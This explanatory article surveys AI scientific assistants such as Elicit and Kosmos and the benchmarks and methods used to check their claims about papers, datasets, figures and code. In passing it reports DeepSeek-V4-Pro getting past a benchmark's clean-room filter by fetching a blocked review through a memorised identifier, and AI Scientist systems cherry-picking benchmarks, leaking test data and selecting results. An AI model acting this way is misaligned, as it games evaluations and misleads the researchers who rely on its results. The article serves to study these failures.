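# AI scientific assistants that work with datasets, figures and code, and how their results can be checked

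## What do AI scientific assistants do, and how was their text-only work checked?

An AI scientific assistant is a computer system that does part of a researcher's work. It might answer one question about a paper or carry out a whole analysis, from a file of measurements to a finished report. The first assistants, around 2021, handled only text. They searched for papers, read abstracts and wrote short summaries with references. Assistants now also take in and produce datasets, figures (plotted charts and scientific images) and source code. Each kind of material is called a modality.

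Whether the assistant works with text, datasets, figures or code, the researcher ends up with a set of claims. A claim is one checkable statement, such as a number, a description of a method or a conclusion. Claims in text can be checked the way students and journal editors already check them, by looking up the reference and reading it.

### The parts of an assistant

An AI scientific assistant is built around a language model, a program that predicts text. In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller, who helped to build the early assistant Elicit, give the example of GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in June 2020. After the words "The dog chased the", GPT-3 assigns a probability of 12% to "cat", 6% to "man", 5% to "car" and 4% to "ball". In training, a model makes a very large number of such predictions on text from the web, and after each wrong one the training procedure adjusts the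 model's parameters to make the right continuation more likely. Summarising, answering questions and writing code can all be posed as text to continue. However, the procedure does not tie the continuation to a source, and GPT-3 sometimes made things up. A researcher who asked it a question directly got a coherent answer but had no way to judge whether to believe it.

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a database of papers and copies what it finds into the model's input, so that the model continues from real passages. Elicit uses semantic search, which ranks papers by closeness of meaning, so it can find a relevant paper that shares no keyword with the question.

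An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search or a piece of code to run, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. The trace is the full record of a run, made up of its actions, code, outputs and intermediate files. Agents that analyse data often work in a computational notebook, a document that shows the output of each block of code (a number, a table, a chart) directly beneath it, with written notes in between. Scientists used notebooks long before agents did, so a colleague can open an agent's notebook and run it again.

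Some language models also accept images. The software converts an image into numbers that the model processes alongside the words, so a researcher can supply a chart and ask the model to read a value from it. *Revolutionizing Scientific Figure Decoding* (2025), a preprint, tests models on this task with stress-strain curves, heatmaps and other figures from materials science.

### From a question to a cited summary

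Text-only assistance runs through a fixed series of steps. Ought's *The Plan for Elicit*, from 2022, describes one early version in detail; Ought was the machine-learning lab that started the product, which then had about 1,500 users a month. A researcher typed in a question, and about ten subtasks ran in sequence. The main ones were these:

1. Search: a model ranked papers by how likely they were to answer the question.
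2. Summary: for each of the top papers, a model read the abstract and wrote a one-sentence answer.
3. Classification: a model judged whether the abstract's answer was closer to yes or no, and whether the study was a randomised trial, a review or something else.
4. Extraction: a model pulled out details such as the sample, the place, the intervention and the outcome measured.
5. Critique: the system went through later papers that cited the study and picked those most likely to criticise its methods.

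The researcher saw the answers next to the papers they came from and could expand an answer to see which parts of the paper Elicit had used.

Ought wanted to train its models by "supervising reasoning processes, not outcomes". It studied how experienced reviewers work, split the work into steps that a person can follow, and built models for the steps. Supervising outcomes would have meant collecting many questions with their finished reviews and training one model to produce a review from a question. Such a model can do well by producing reviews that merely look right. For a question about caffeine and longevity, Ought's plan sketches a process that starts with the thousand most promising papers, then keeps those published after 2015, then the randomised trials, then trials with at least 100 participants, and finally those on humans. A researcher can object to the cut-off at 100 without knowing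 the true effect of caffeine on longevity.

Ought's main argument for supervising a system's steps was that many research questions have no answer key, or will have one only decades from now, and until then people can judge only the steps. Ought also expected systems of this kind to avoid some of the safety risks of training on end results alone. In October 2023 Elicit, by then a separate company, listed process supervision as one of its two main contributions to AI safety.

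The plan acknowledges that each new step needs its own training data and that small errors can accumulate along the chain. If each of ten steps were independently right 97% of the time, all ten would be right in only 74% of runs. Even when Ought gave GPT-3 an entire abstract and a few worked examples, the model sometimes wrote claims that the abstract did not support, although it could have copied the most relevant line. Further training on sample answers made the claims more relevant but at first made fabrication worse. Better training data then reduced it but did not eliminate it. The lab's next idea was a verifier, a second model that judges whether the abstract supports the summary.

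Elicit now handles far more than abstracts. Its help page describes a Research Agent that searches more than 138 million papers as well as trial registries, regulatory documents and the open web, accepts up to 100 uploaded files and draws charts on request. Its launch post adds data analyses, bioinformatics and mathematical calculations. According to Elicit's *Extracting data from a table or figure within a paper*, only the two most expensive plans can read values from figures. Every plan can extract data from tables, but even this occasionally fails. On its product page, *Research Agent*, Elicit promises a link from every claim to the exact passage, table or figure behind it. These are all the vendor's own descriptions, and although the links save readers from searching for the passage, they still have to read it to check the claim.

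### Two questions for every sentence

Checking a text-only answer means determining, for each sentence with a reference, whether the cited source exists and whether the cited passage supports the sentence.

In an invented example, an assistant writes, "Magnesium tablets help older adults fall asleep 17 minutes faster (Harlow and Chen, 2019)." To answer the first question, the researcher looks up the title or the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article, and compares the authors, journal and year. Machine-written papers sometimes contain invented references, and if no such paper turns up, the check ends there. If the paper is real, the researcher reads the relevant passage. Here it says that after eight weeks the magnesium group fell asleep 17 minutes sooner than at the start of the study, that the placebo group improved by 14 minutes, and that the difference between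 the groups was not statistically significant. The assistant's sentence is wrong, even though the paper exists and contains the number, because it credits the tablets with the full 17 minutes when the placebo group improved nearly as much.

Answering the second question takes some judgement, but anyone who knows the field can do it by comparing just the sentence and the passage, without repeating the research. Elicit has built tools for this comparison. Its log of updates lists a better interface for verifying answers on 1 August 2024 and, two weeks later, a way to verify individual claims in long answers (Elicit, 2026).

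Every sentence in a summary can pass both questions and the summary can still mislead. For example, the assistant may have missed six trials that found no effect, and a reader who opens only the cited papers won't find them. Asking researchers which answer they prefer doesn't help much either. On SciArena, a platform from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), 1,693 users compared pairs of cited answers with the models' names hidden and cast 3,919 votes. Users could vote for the answer they preferred without opening any of the references.

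### Scoring whole answers against experts

A stricter test compares the whole answer with what experts concluded from the literature. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) does this with SciConBench, a benchmark built from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. For each Cochrane review, a team of experts gathers the studies on one medical question, judges the quality of the evidence and writes a conclusion, a process that can take more than two years. Jung and colleagues turned each review's stated objective into a question and kept the experts' conclusion as the reference answer. The collection grows every month, according to the SciConBench dashboard, and held 9,214 questions in October 2026.

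Scoring begins by splitting the assistant's text and the experts' text into atomic facts, each a single piece of information. A language model judge then labels every fact. Factual precision is the share of the assistant's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. An answer with 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2, gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Factual recall is the share of the experts' facts that the assistant's answer covers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either is low.

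An assistant with a web browser could find the Cochrane review itself and copy its conclusion, which is a form of data leakage. Jung and colleagues therefore put the systems in a "clean room", a filter that removes Cochrane pages, anything with the review's title and search results dated after its publication. They tested the filter by hand on 150 search results and web pages. It averaged 0.93 for precision (the share of its flags that were right) and 0.97 for recall (the share of real problems that it flagged). The filter still needed repairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got past it by using a memorised identifier to request a review from another database.

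| System | Round | Web access | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | launch | open | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 |
| o3-deep-research | launch | clean room | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| OpenEvidence | launch | open | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | September 2026 | clean room | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.411 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | September 2026 | clean room | 0.284 | 0.463 | 0.324 |
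| claude-opus-5.5 | September 2026 | clean room | 0.264 | 0.481 | 0.312 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research was the best clean-room system at launch, but its score fell by a third when it could no longer access the reviews. In the September 2026 round, gpt-6.1-sol scored 0.411 and the other six models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The top score seems to have improved, but the two rounds used different reviews (268 and 185), so the size of the gain is uncertain. OpenEvidence, a commercial tool for clinicians, had access to the open web, including the Cochrane reviews, but half of its conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

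A fact lowers precision if the review does not support it, even if it is true, as with a real side effect that the review never mentions. When gpt-5.1 answered without any tools, the reviews supported 37% of its facts, contradicted 4% and did neither for the remaining 59%. The labels are also noisy. Two doctors who judged the same facts by hand agreed on 69% of the precision labels, and the model judge agreed with them about as often. High scores are still possible, since the experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers. No independent human team has taken the test. Even a small share of contradicted facts can affect many conclusions. Depending on the system, between 45% and 84% of the conclusions at launch contained at least one contradiction.

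The assistants seem to be weaker at synthesis than at search. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs closely and found failures of synthesis in 18, such as overstating evidence that was "very uncertain" or giving an effect size that no retrieved source contained. They found failures in finding or choosing sources in 6. Twenty logs is a small sample, but the scores fit this pattern, since gpt-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory alone and 0.300 with clean-room searching. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* gave the models the same studies that the experts had, so no search was needed, and concluded on its MedEvidence page that the models cannot yet match the experts reliably. Results for separate steps can look much better than results for the whole task. Elicit reports, from its own measurements, 95% recall in search and 96% in data extraction across 994 Cochrane reviews,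 but neither figure measures whether the final conclusion is right.

A reader who asked the second question of every sentence would catch an invented effect size, but this would be slow. The doctors needed about six minutes per fact, and gpt-5.1's clean-room conclusions averaged 53 facts. At that pace, fully checking one paragraph would take more than five hours.

### The move to figures, data and code

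Assistants began working with other kinds of material long before anyone had solved the problem with text. The AI Scientist appeared in 2024 and Kosmos in late 2025. Elicit (2025) launched its research agents in beta on 9 December 2025, a week after it announced support for figures. Uploaded data and data analyses appeared in its log on 5 August 2026. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field up to June 2026. It adds FARS and ARIS to the list of systems, and treats coding and experiments, and tables and figures, as research stages separate from literature review. According to the survey, AI systems at all stages produce plausible output faster than they can show it to be correct. Also in 2026, Terminal-Bench released a first set of 70 scientific research tasks for agents. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, solved 30.0% of them.

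## What changes when the evidence is a dataset, a figure or a program?

A researcher can check a cited sentence against the text of its source. Suppose she instead gives an assistant a spreadsheet of measurements from two groups of cells, one of them treated with a drug. The assistant reports, "Expression of gene X is 2.1 times higher in treated cells (p = 0.003, Figure 2b)." Expression is a measure of how active a gene is, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. Figure 2b appears where a reference would, but the assistant drew it from the same calculation that produced the 2.1.

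### Why reading is no longer enough

No passage states the result, and neither 2.1 nor 0.003 is among the 24 measurements in the spreadsheet. To check the sentence, the researcher has to reproduce both numbers, either by running the assistant's code on the same data (re-execution) or by writing her own analysis. This usually takes much longer than reading a passage. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) assume in *Kosmos*, a paper on the assistant of that name, that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis in a notebook, while the doctors who checked SciConBench answers needed about six minutes per fact.

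An analysis can be reproduced exactly and still answer the wrong question. Suppose the 24 measurements come from six dishes of cells, three treated and three untreated, with four samples from each dish. The assistant correctly runs a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, on the 12 treated and 12 untreated samples. But samples from one dish resemble each other because they share the same batch of cells and the same conditions. The researcher wants to know whether the drug would work in a new dish, so she has three independent results per group, not 12. When she runs the t-test on the six dish averages, the p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.18.

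She can only notice this if she knows that the assistant counted samples rather than dishes, which the sentence omits. It also omits most of the other choices behind the result, such as which samples the assistant dropped and how many genes it tested before settling on gene X. If the assistant tested 20,000 genes and the drug affected none of them, about 60 would still have a p-value of 0.003 or lower.

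Hidden choices have caused trouble in real systems. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes an evaluation in which Luo and colleagues found that two open-source AI Scientist systems picked favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and selected results after seeing them. A reader of the finished papers could easily miss these problems, and Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect them. AI auditors also find fewer errors when they see only the report. Outsiders often cannot get these records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released traces or random seeds, the numbers that make a program repeat the same random choices.

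Comparing the parts of a report doesn't help much either, because an error in one modality passes into the next. Suppose someone swapped the labels of two dishes in the spreadsheet. The code calculates with the swapped labels, the figure shows the result, and the sentence describes the figure, so all three agree. Agreement between two papers is at least some evidence, since different people usually wrote them from different data, but a figure and a sentence that come from one spreadsheet share its errors. Ding and colleagues point out that assistants made up of several agents add more steps through which an error can pass, because one agent's output becomes another's input.

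### Following one number back to the data

The researcher therefore has to work backwards from the sentence, through the figure and the code, to the dataset.

| Step | What she has to check | What a reader of the text alone could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Do the numbers match the figure and the output of the code? Does "2.1 times higher" mean 2.1 or 3.1 times as high? | The ambiguous wording, or a different number elsewhere in the report |
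| Figure 2b | Does it show gene X? Is the axis linear or logarithmic? What do the error bars stand for? Did one run of the code produce both the figure and the p-value? | A caption that names another gene or gives another number of samples |
| Code | Which rows did it drop? How did it calculate the ratio? Which test did it run, and on how many independent results? How many genes did it test? | Mistakes in whatever the methods paragraph happens to describe |
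| Dataset | Do the labels match the dishes? What are the units? Has someone already transformed the values? Does a zero mean no expression or a missing measurement? | Almost nothing, unless a value is plainly impossible |

The ratio could be wrong in a way that only the code and dataset together would reveal. Expression data often come as base-2 logarithms, on which an increase of 1 means a doubling. Suppose the untreated dishes measure 4.80, 5.60 and 6.40 on this scale, and the treated dishes 5.87, 6.67 and 7.47. The group averages are 5.60 and 6.67, the difference is 1.07, and the ratio is 2^1.07, or about 2.1. If the code had divided one average by the other, it would have returned 1.19 without an error message. Someone who reads only the code can't tell whether it should subtract or divide, because that depends on whether the file contains logarithms. When Mitchener and colleagues gave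 Kosmos a set of protein measurements from brain cells, they included a note that the data were already log2-transformed.

A more detailed report lets a reader catch more errors. If the assistant had added "t = 3.34, 22 degrees of freedom", a reader who knew about the six dishes could have spotted the counting mistake without seeing any data. In this test, the degrees of freedom are the number of independent results minus two, so 22 means the assistant counted 24 results as independent, whereas six dishes leave only four degrees of freedom. But more statistical detail would not expose the swapped labels, which the researcher can find only by checking the lab's records or asking the person who filled the dishes.

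### A notebook or a paper behind every statement

Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released on 5 November 2025, records the path from each claim back to its evidence. The launch post, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), describes the company as a commercial spinout of FutureHouse, which developed an earlier assistant called Robin.

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 GB, and Kosmos works in cycles of up to ten parallel tasks. A data-analysis agent writes and runs code in notebooks, and a literature agent finds and reads papers. Summaries of their results go into a shared record, which Mitchener and colleagues call a structured world model, and Kosmos uses it to choose the next cycle's tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and includes, on average, 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, in which the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read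 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement and figure cites either a notebook or a paper. ScientistOne, a system that Ding and colleagues mention, also attaches an explicit chain of evidence to its claims.

A researcher can ask the same two questions about a cited notebook as about a cited paper, get a yes to both, and still have a wrong number. One Kosmos report gave a very strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule, and a type of membrane fat in the brains of mice kept at normal body temperature. An expert who redid the analysis found that the agent had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice. With the right values, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.3). Someone who only followed the link would presumably have found a notebook that matched the report.

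Another statement from the same dataset held up. It gave a correlation of r = 0.744 between two molecules after adjustment for a third, with p = 0.149, and the expert reproduced both numbers exactly. Even without the data, a reader can confirm that the two numbers are consistent. The group had six mice, so t = r√(3/(1 − r²)) = 1.93, which with three degrees of freedom gives p = 0.149. However, this check can't detect whether mice were mixed up in the data.

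In work on solar cells, Kosmos miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's quality, from the raw electrical curves. The mistake came to light because the researchers already had a summary table with the correct values. They then told Kosmos to use the table whenever its calculations disagreed with it. Researchers usually have no such table for a new result.

### What 102 statements can show

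The two mouse statements come from the developers' own test of Kosmos's accuracy. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative, and asked expert scientists to label each "supported" or "refuted". The experts could not see the code or papers behind the statements. They checked the data-analysis statements by writing their own analyses in Python, and the literature statements by searching the literature. For interpretations, they judged whether the conclusion followed from the reported results.

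| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The paper gives the percentages and the total of 102 but not the counts for each type. Only one set of whole numbers fits them, so the counts in the table are safe. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. For a share p of n statements, with z = 1.96, the limits are

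(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For interpretations this gives 0.566 ± 0.203. The true rate could therefore be well below half or about three-quarters, so a laboratory can learn little about how far to trust Kosmos's interpretations from a sample of 19. The sample does suggest that they are less reliable than the data analyses. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for 47 of 55 against 11 of 19. This p-value is probably too low, because the test assumes the statements are independent. They came from only three reports, and one bad analysis can make several statements in the same report wrong. The sample shows no sign of a difference between data analysis and literature.

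The percentages also measure different things. A data-analysis statement passed if the expert's own analysis supported its central idea, even if the exact numbers differed. For interpretations, the experts had to assume that the results were correct, so an interpretation could pass even if it rested on a wrong number. Experts could at first answer "unsure". If they did so because a statement was unclear, the developers clarified it or added information and asked for a definite verdict, so some of the scores are for improved versions of what Kosmos wrote.

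Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that none of the ratings measured whether Kosmos's questions were good. They think Kosmos did badly on interpretation because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Their evaluators also noted that it makes overly strong claims.

Each discovery in a Kosmos report comes with about 25 claims, which rest on eight or nine agent tasks. At an accuracy of 79.4%, about five of the 25 would be wrong, and the reader doesn't know which ones. If all the tasks were data analyses, redoing them at two hours each would take 16 to 18 hours. Following the links is faster, but a reader who did only that would probably have missed the mixed-up mice.

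### Which checks deserve the most trust?

Ding and colleagues rank the checks available to research agents in eight tiers. A check ranks higher if a claim that passes it is more certain to be true, and if it is harder for a system to pass without being right. The survey deals mainly with computer science, but the last column of this table extends the ranking to datasets, figures and code in general.

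| Tier | Check | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof, verified by a proof assistant | A mathematical property of an algorithm |
| II | Executable tests and re-execution | Code that passes tests written by someone else; a number or figure regenerated from the dataset |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | New dishes of treated and untreated cells |
| IV | Comparison with a cited source | A sentence that matches its paper; a number that matches its notebook |
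| V | Proxy scores, including those of a trained verifier | A model trained to score analyses |
| VI | Judgement of a human expert | A statistician's view of whether the test suits the experiment |
| VII | Agreement between agents, and other weak signals | Two agents that accept the same conclusion |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | A language model that looks at a chart and approves it |

The proof assistant in Tier I is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. No comparable check exists for a claim about cells. Datasets and code can reach Tier II if the researcher has both. The Kosmos rule that every statement must cite a notebook or a paper reaches only Tier IV until someone reruns the notebook or redoes the analysis.

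A check in a high tier can still miss errors. If the researcher re-executes the code for gene X, she will get 2.1 and 0.003 again, and the result will pass a Tier II check with the counting mistake still in it. A statistician (Tier VI) would probably object to the mistake at once. Re-execution would also miss swapped labels, but an experiment with new dishes (Tier III) would probably expose them. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number. They also point out that a reproduction is judged against the published number, so a faulty analysis can pass if it happens to give a similar one. The tiers are best read as ranking how hard it is for a wrong result to pass each check on the point it tests, and a claim like the one about gene X needs several of these checks.

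Agreement between repeated runs of the same agent is limited evidence for a finding. To confirm a finding about Alzheimer's disease, Mitchener and colleagues gave the data-analysis agent the same dataset and the claim, and asked it to test the claim. All five runs supported it. Each run recomputed the result, which gives the finding some support, but all five could have made the same mistake, and their instructions included the expected answer. The team also compared the finding with a separate dataset, which is better evidence.

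The ranking applies to single claims, because one report can contain claims with very different support. In a run on heart disease, Kosmos concluded that higher blood levels of a protein called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. Human researchers independently analysed the same genetic data. Each analysis found 32 statistically significant proteins, 31 of which were the same. The estimated effect of SOD2 was −0.231 in Kosmos's analysis and −0.258 in theirs. Kosmos also proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a binding site for a small RNA molecule, but current databases do not predict a binding site there. The independent analysis is a strong check on the effect estimate, but the mechanism is still a guess that laboratory experiments would have to test. Ding and colleagues warn that readers often find an interpretation more credible because it appears next to the best-supported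 claim.

Checks on figures can fall almost anywhere in the ranking. A researcher who has the dataset and the code can redraw Figure 2b and compare the two versions, which is a Tier II check. If she has only the image, the values have to be read off it, which is a Tier VI check when a careful human does it and a Tier VIII check when a language model does. According to Ding and colleagues, models that read charts often make up an answer when the chart does not contain the information, so a model's approval of a figure adds little evidence that the figure is correct.

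## How well do AI systems read and draw figures, and how can a figure be checked?

Researchers often need a number that appears only in a figure. An old paper may include a plot but not the data behind it, so anyone who wants to reuse the results has to read the values off the image. An AI assistant can do this in seconds. How far to trust its answer depends on whether the researcher asked what the figure shows in general or asked for the value of a particular point.

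### From a pixel to a value

Vision-language models are language models that accept images. They cut an image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers.

A model can misjudge several patches of a chart and still report correctly that a curve rises, because the rise is visible in many other patches. An exact value is harder to read because it depends on where one point lies between two axis labels, and an error of a few pixels can change it.

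The calculation itself is short. Let p₁ and p₂ be the pixel positions of two ticks on the axis, v₁ and v₂ the values printed beside them, and p the position of the point. The point lies a fraction f of the way from the first tick to the second:

f = (p − p₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the value is

v = v₁ + f(v₂ − v₁)

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the value is

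v = v₁ × (v₂/v₁)^f

Suppose the tick for 1 is at pixel 400, the tick for 100 is at pixel 200, and the point is at pixel 300. Software usually counts pixels from the top of the image, so higher points have lower numbers. The point is halfway between the ticks, so f = 0.5. On a logarithmic axis its value is 100^0.5 = 10. Someone who takes the axis to be linear gets 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5, about five times the correct value. The two ticks fit both formulas, but a third can show which is right. A tick for 10 would be at pixel 300 on a logarithmic axis and at about pixel 382 on a linear one.

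The effect of a small reading error also depends on the scale. On this logarithmic axis, an error of one pixel changes the value by 2.3% everywhere. On the linear axis, one pixel is worth about 0.5, which is an error of about 0.5% near 100 but 50% near 1. The highest value in a 16-pixel patch on the logarithmic axis is 1.45 times the lowest.

An assistant that can run code could locate the ticks and apply the right formula. A model that answers directly from the image gives a number without tick positions that a reader could inspect.

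### Finding the right curve and misreading it

*Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 100 charts of the kind that professionals use at work, such as survival curves, wind maps and children's growth charts. A practitioner wrote the question for each chart and three other experts checked it. For 51 of the answers, the experts set a range that allowed for the chart's precision. The models received the image and the question but no tools, so they could not crop, zoom or run code. The 18 models ran in 30 configurations, and each configuration answered every question 20 times.

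GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning did best, with 45.0% of its attempts correct. The same model scored 39.5% with default settings. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 35.9%, Claude Fable 5 scored 34.8% with maximum reasoning, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 9.0%.

Models often found the right curve but misjudged its position. One question asked for the median height of four-year-old girls. The expected answer was 101.0 cm, and the experts accepted 100 to 101 cm. One model followed the correct curve but answered 101.5 cm. Garre and colleagues list several possible causes of such errors, including treating a nonlinear scale as linear, using the wrong tick interval and settling on the nearest printed label. Models also missed thin features. In a Sankey diagram, which draws flows as bands of different widths, every model found the largest flow into one sector but missed the three thinner ones beside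 it.

Reading some charts also takes knowledge that the image doesn't contain. One engineering chart gave the size of the stone apron that protects the ground below a drainage pipe, and the flow in the question was below the curve's range. Engineers use the curve's lowest value in that case, which gives a width of 30 feet. Many models extended the curve instead, and one used an invented formula and answered 44 feet.

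More reasoning helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the median gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. But in the longer answers, Garre and colleagues often saw a model reason from a misread value without looking at the chart again. Such an answer is hard to check by reading it, because the formula, procedure and arithmetic can all be correct.

The 45% is not a success rate for ordinary charts, because Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least one leading model had failed it, and an answer with several parts scored zero unless every part was right. On CharXiv, an older benchmark built from figures in scientific papers, the best model now scores 93%. The published margin of 1.1 points seems to cover only the variation between repeated attempts. If the 100 questions are treated as a sample from a larger set of similar questions, the uncertainty could be as much as ten points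 either way. The scores date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Models are also better at describing laboratory plots than at extracting measurements from them. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 243 samples of the plots physicists use to tune quantum computers. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 out of 100 for describing a plot but 64.3 for extracting the physical parameters from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best extraction score without examples, 71.5, and a single worked example raised its score to 84.5. Language models graded the descriptions and a program graded the parameters, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

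Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026), in *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, asked mostly smaller models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about 200 computer-generated figures. Accuracy generally fell as the number of panels and plotted elements grew, although it fell little for some models. The models counted the bars in a histogram correctly when there were few, but tended to undercount when there were many. Most also made more mistakes copying vertical axis labels than horizontal ones, which matters because the label often gives the unit.

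### Reading a whole chart into a table

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, needs all the plotted values with the right labels. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, drew 1,000 charts from World Bank data, so they knew every true value. None of the charts had their values printed on them. The models had to return a table, and each entry was scored by how well its labels and value matched the original.

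GPT-5.1 scored 51.3 out of 100. It lost 22.8 points for misread values, 10.1 for data points that did not exist, and about 16 for missing data points and wrong labels. The 22.8-point loss gives little indication of how far off a typical reading was.

| Chart type | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped bars | 95.2 | 67.9 | 48.4 |
| Stacked bars | 89.4 | 69.7 | 31.5 |
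| Lines | 87.7 | 38.5 | 28.1 |
| Areas | 79.2 | 29.5 | 13.9 |
| All | 87.8 | 51.3 | 30.4 |

Bars have a clear edge to read, and the grouped bar charts also showed fewer years than the line and area charts. In an area chart, the filled regions may overlap or be stacked, so the model has to work out where each series begins. The model used mattered even more than the type of chart, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing better on area charts than GPT-5.1 did on bar charts.

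Some benchmarks report much higher scores, partly because their tests are less demanding. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested nine general models on 300 computer-generated charts from the ChartX collection. They scored between 79.1% and 96.0%, while DePlot, an older model built to turn charts into tables, scored 74.3%. Much of their lead came from box plots, for which DePlot returned only one value per box. A reading counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true value, regardless of which group the model assigned it to.

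As Carstensen points out, both rules can hide errors that would change a meta-analysis. Suppose the two groups in a trial have averages of 20.0 and 22.0, with a standard deviation of 5, so the standardised difference is (22.0 − 20.0)/5 = 0.40. If the model reads the averages as 21.0 and 20.9, the difference becomes −0.02. If it reads them as 19.0 and 23.1, the difference becomes 0.82. All four readings are within 5% of the true values. If the model swaps the two averages, the difference becomes −0.40 and the treatment appears to have the opposite effect, but the reading still scores 100%.

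Some models score much lower when the tolerance is stricter. On 529 charts from another collection, PlotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 89.0% to 74.8% when Carstensen reduced the tolerance from 5% to 1%, and GPT-5.4 nano's fell from 56.7% to 31.7%.

### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark can also mark a correct reading as wrong if its reference data are faulty. Carstensen found such faults for eight ChartX figures. Some reference tables had columns missing from the chart, some plotting scripts contained typos, and some references listed totals for stacked bars instead of the individual segments. None of the eight was among the 300 charts used for the scores, but Carstensen did not audit those 300.

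The eight were found because several models disagreed with the reference. In *BEAR-Bench*, Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues (2026) used a similar signal for questions about business and scientific documents, flagging every question on which at least three models gave the same answer and the grader marked all the models wrong. When people checked the flagged questions, 99% had a wrong or ambiguous reference answer. Agreement between models is weak evidence that a reading is right, but when several models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, someone should check the key.

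PlotPick's first version contained a larger mistake. It claimed that all six models tested at the time had beaten DePlot on both collections. But 427 of the 529 PlotQA charts were horizontal bar charts with years as categories, and the scoring code had compared the answers with the years instead of the bar lengths. A model could score well just by including a column of years. The code ran without errors and returned plausible scores between 86% and 99%. After the correction, two models matched or slightly beat DePlot and four scored below it, and Carstensen withdrew the claim.

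### Right answers from the wrong evidence

A model may misread a figure and still answer a question about it correctly. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CrossPanel*, compiled 2,650 multiple-choice questions about scientific figures with several panels. Many of the questions require two steps, such as picking out a group of patients by its score in one panel and then reading its result in another. For 251 questions, the team also examined the explanations that 15 models gave with their answers. GPT-6 Astra compared each explanation with a human-reviewed record of the facts and judged whether the model had picked the right object, applied the right experimental conditions, matched the object correctly across panels and read the result correctly.

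Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best. It answered 190 of the 251 questions correctly, and 16 of those answers (8.4%) came with at least one explicit factual error. For Molmo2-8B, a small open model, 56.6% of correct answers came with such an error. InternVL3.5-38B, for example, chose the correct state of a protein but reported a change of about −10 percentage points when the figure showed −6. A researcher who copied its explanation would have recorded the wrong number.

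Models can often pick the right option for reasons unrelated to what the figure shows. Lu and colleagues asked 247 of the questions with and without the figure. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right 67.3% of the time with the figure and 34.5% without it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Two InternVL models scored only about five percentage points higher with the figure, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also changed its answer on 82 of the questions when the options appeared in a different order.

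The explanations may not show how a model reached its answer, since the model could have chosen an option first and justified it afterwards. The labels also come from a language model, which makes mistakes too. But a researcher reading an assistant's report sees only the written explanation, so errors in it matter whatever their cause.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 250 figures from scientific papers after blurring single labels or values. In one chart the blurred label was "Academic Funding". When asked about it, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that was not in the chart. In 228 cases the blurred item could not be worked out from the rest of the figure. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the problem in 8% of these cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 71%, while none of the other six models exceeded 19%. GPT-5.2 had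 written the best descriptions of the intact figures, so a good description does not show that a model will acknowledge what it can't read.

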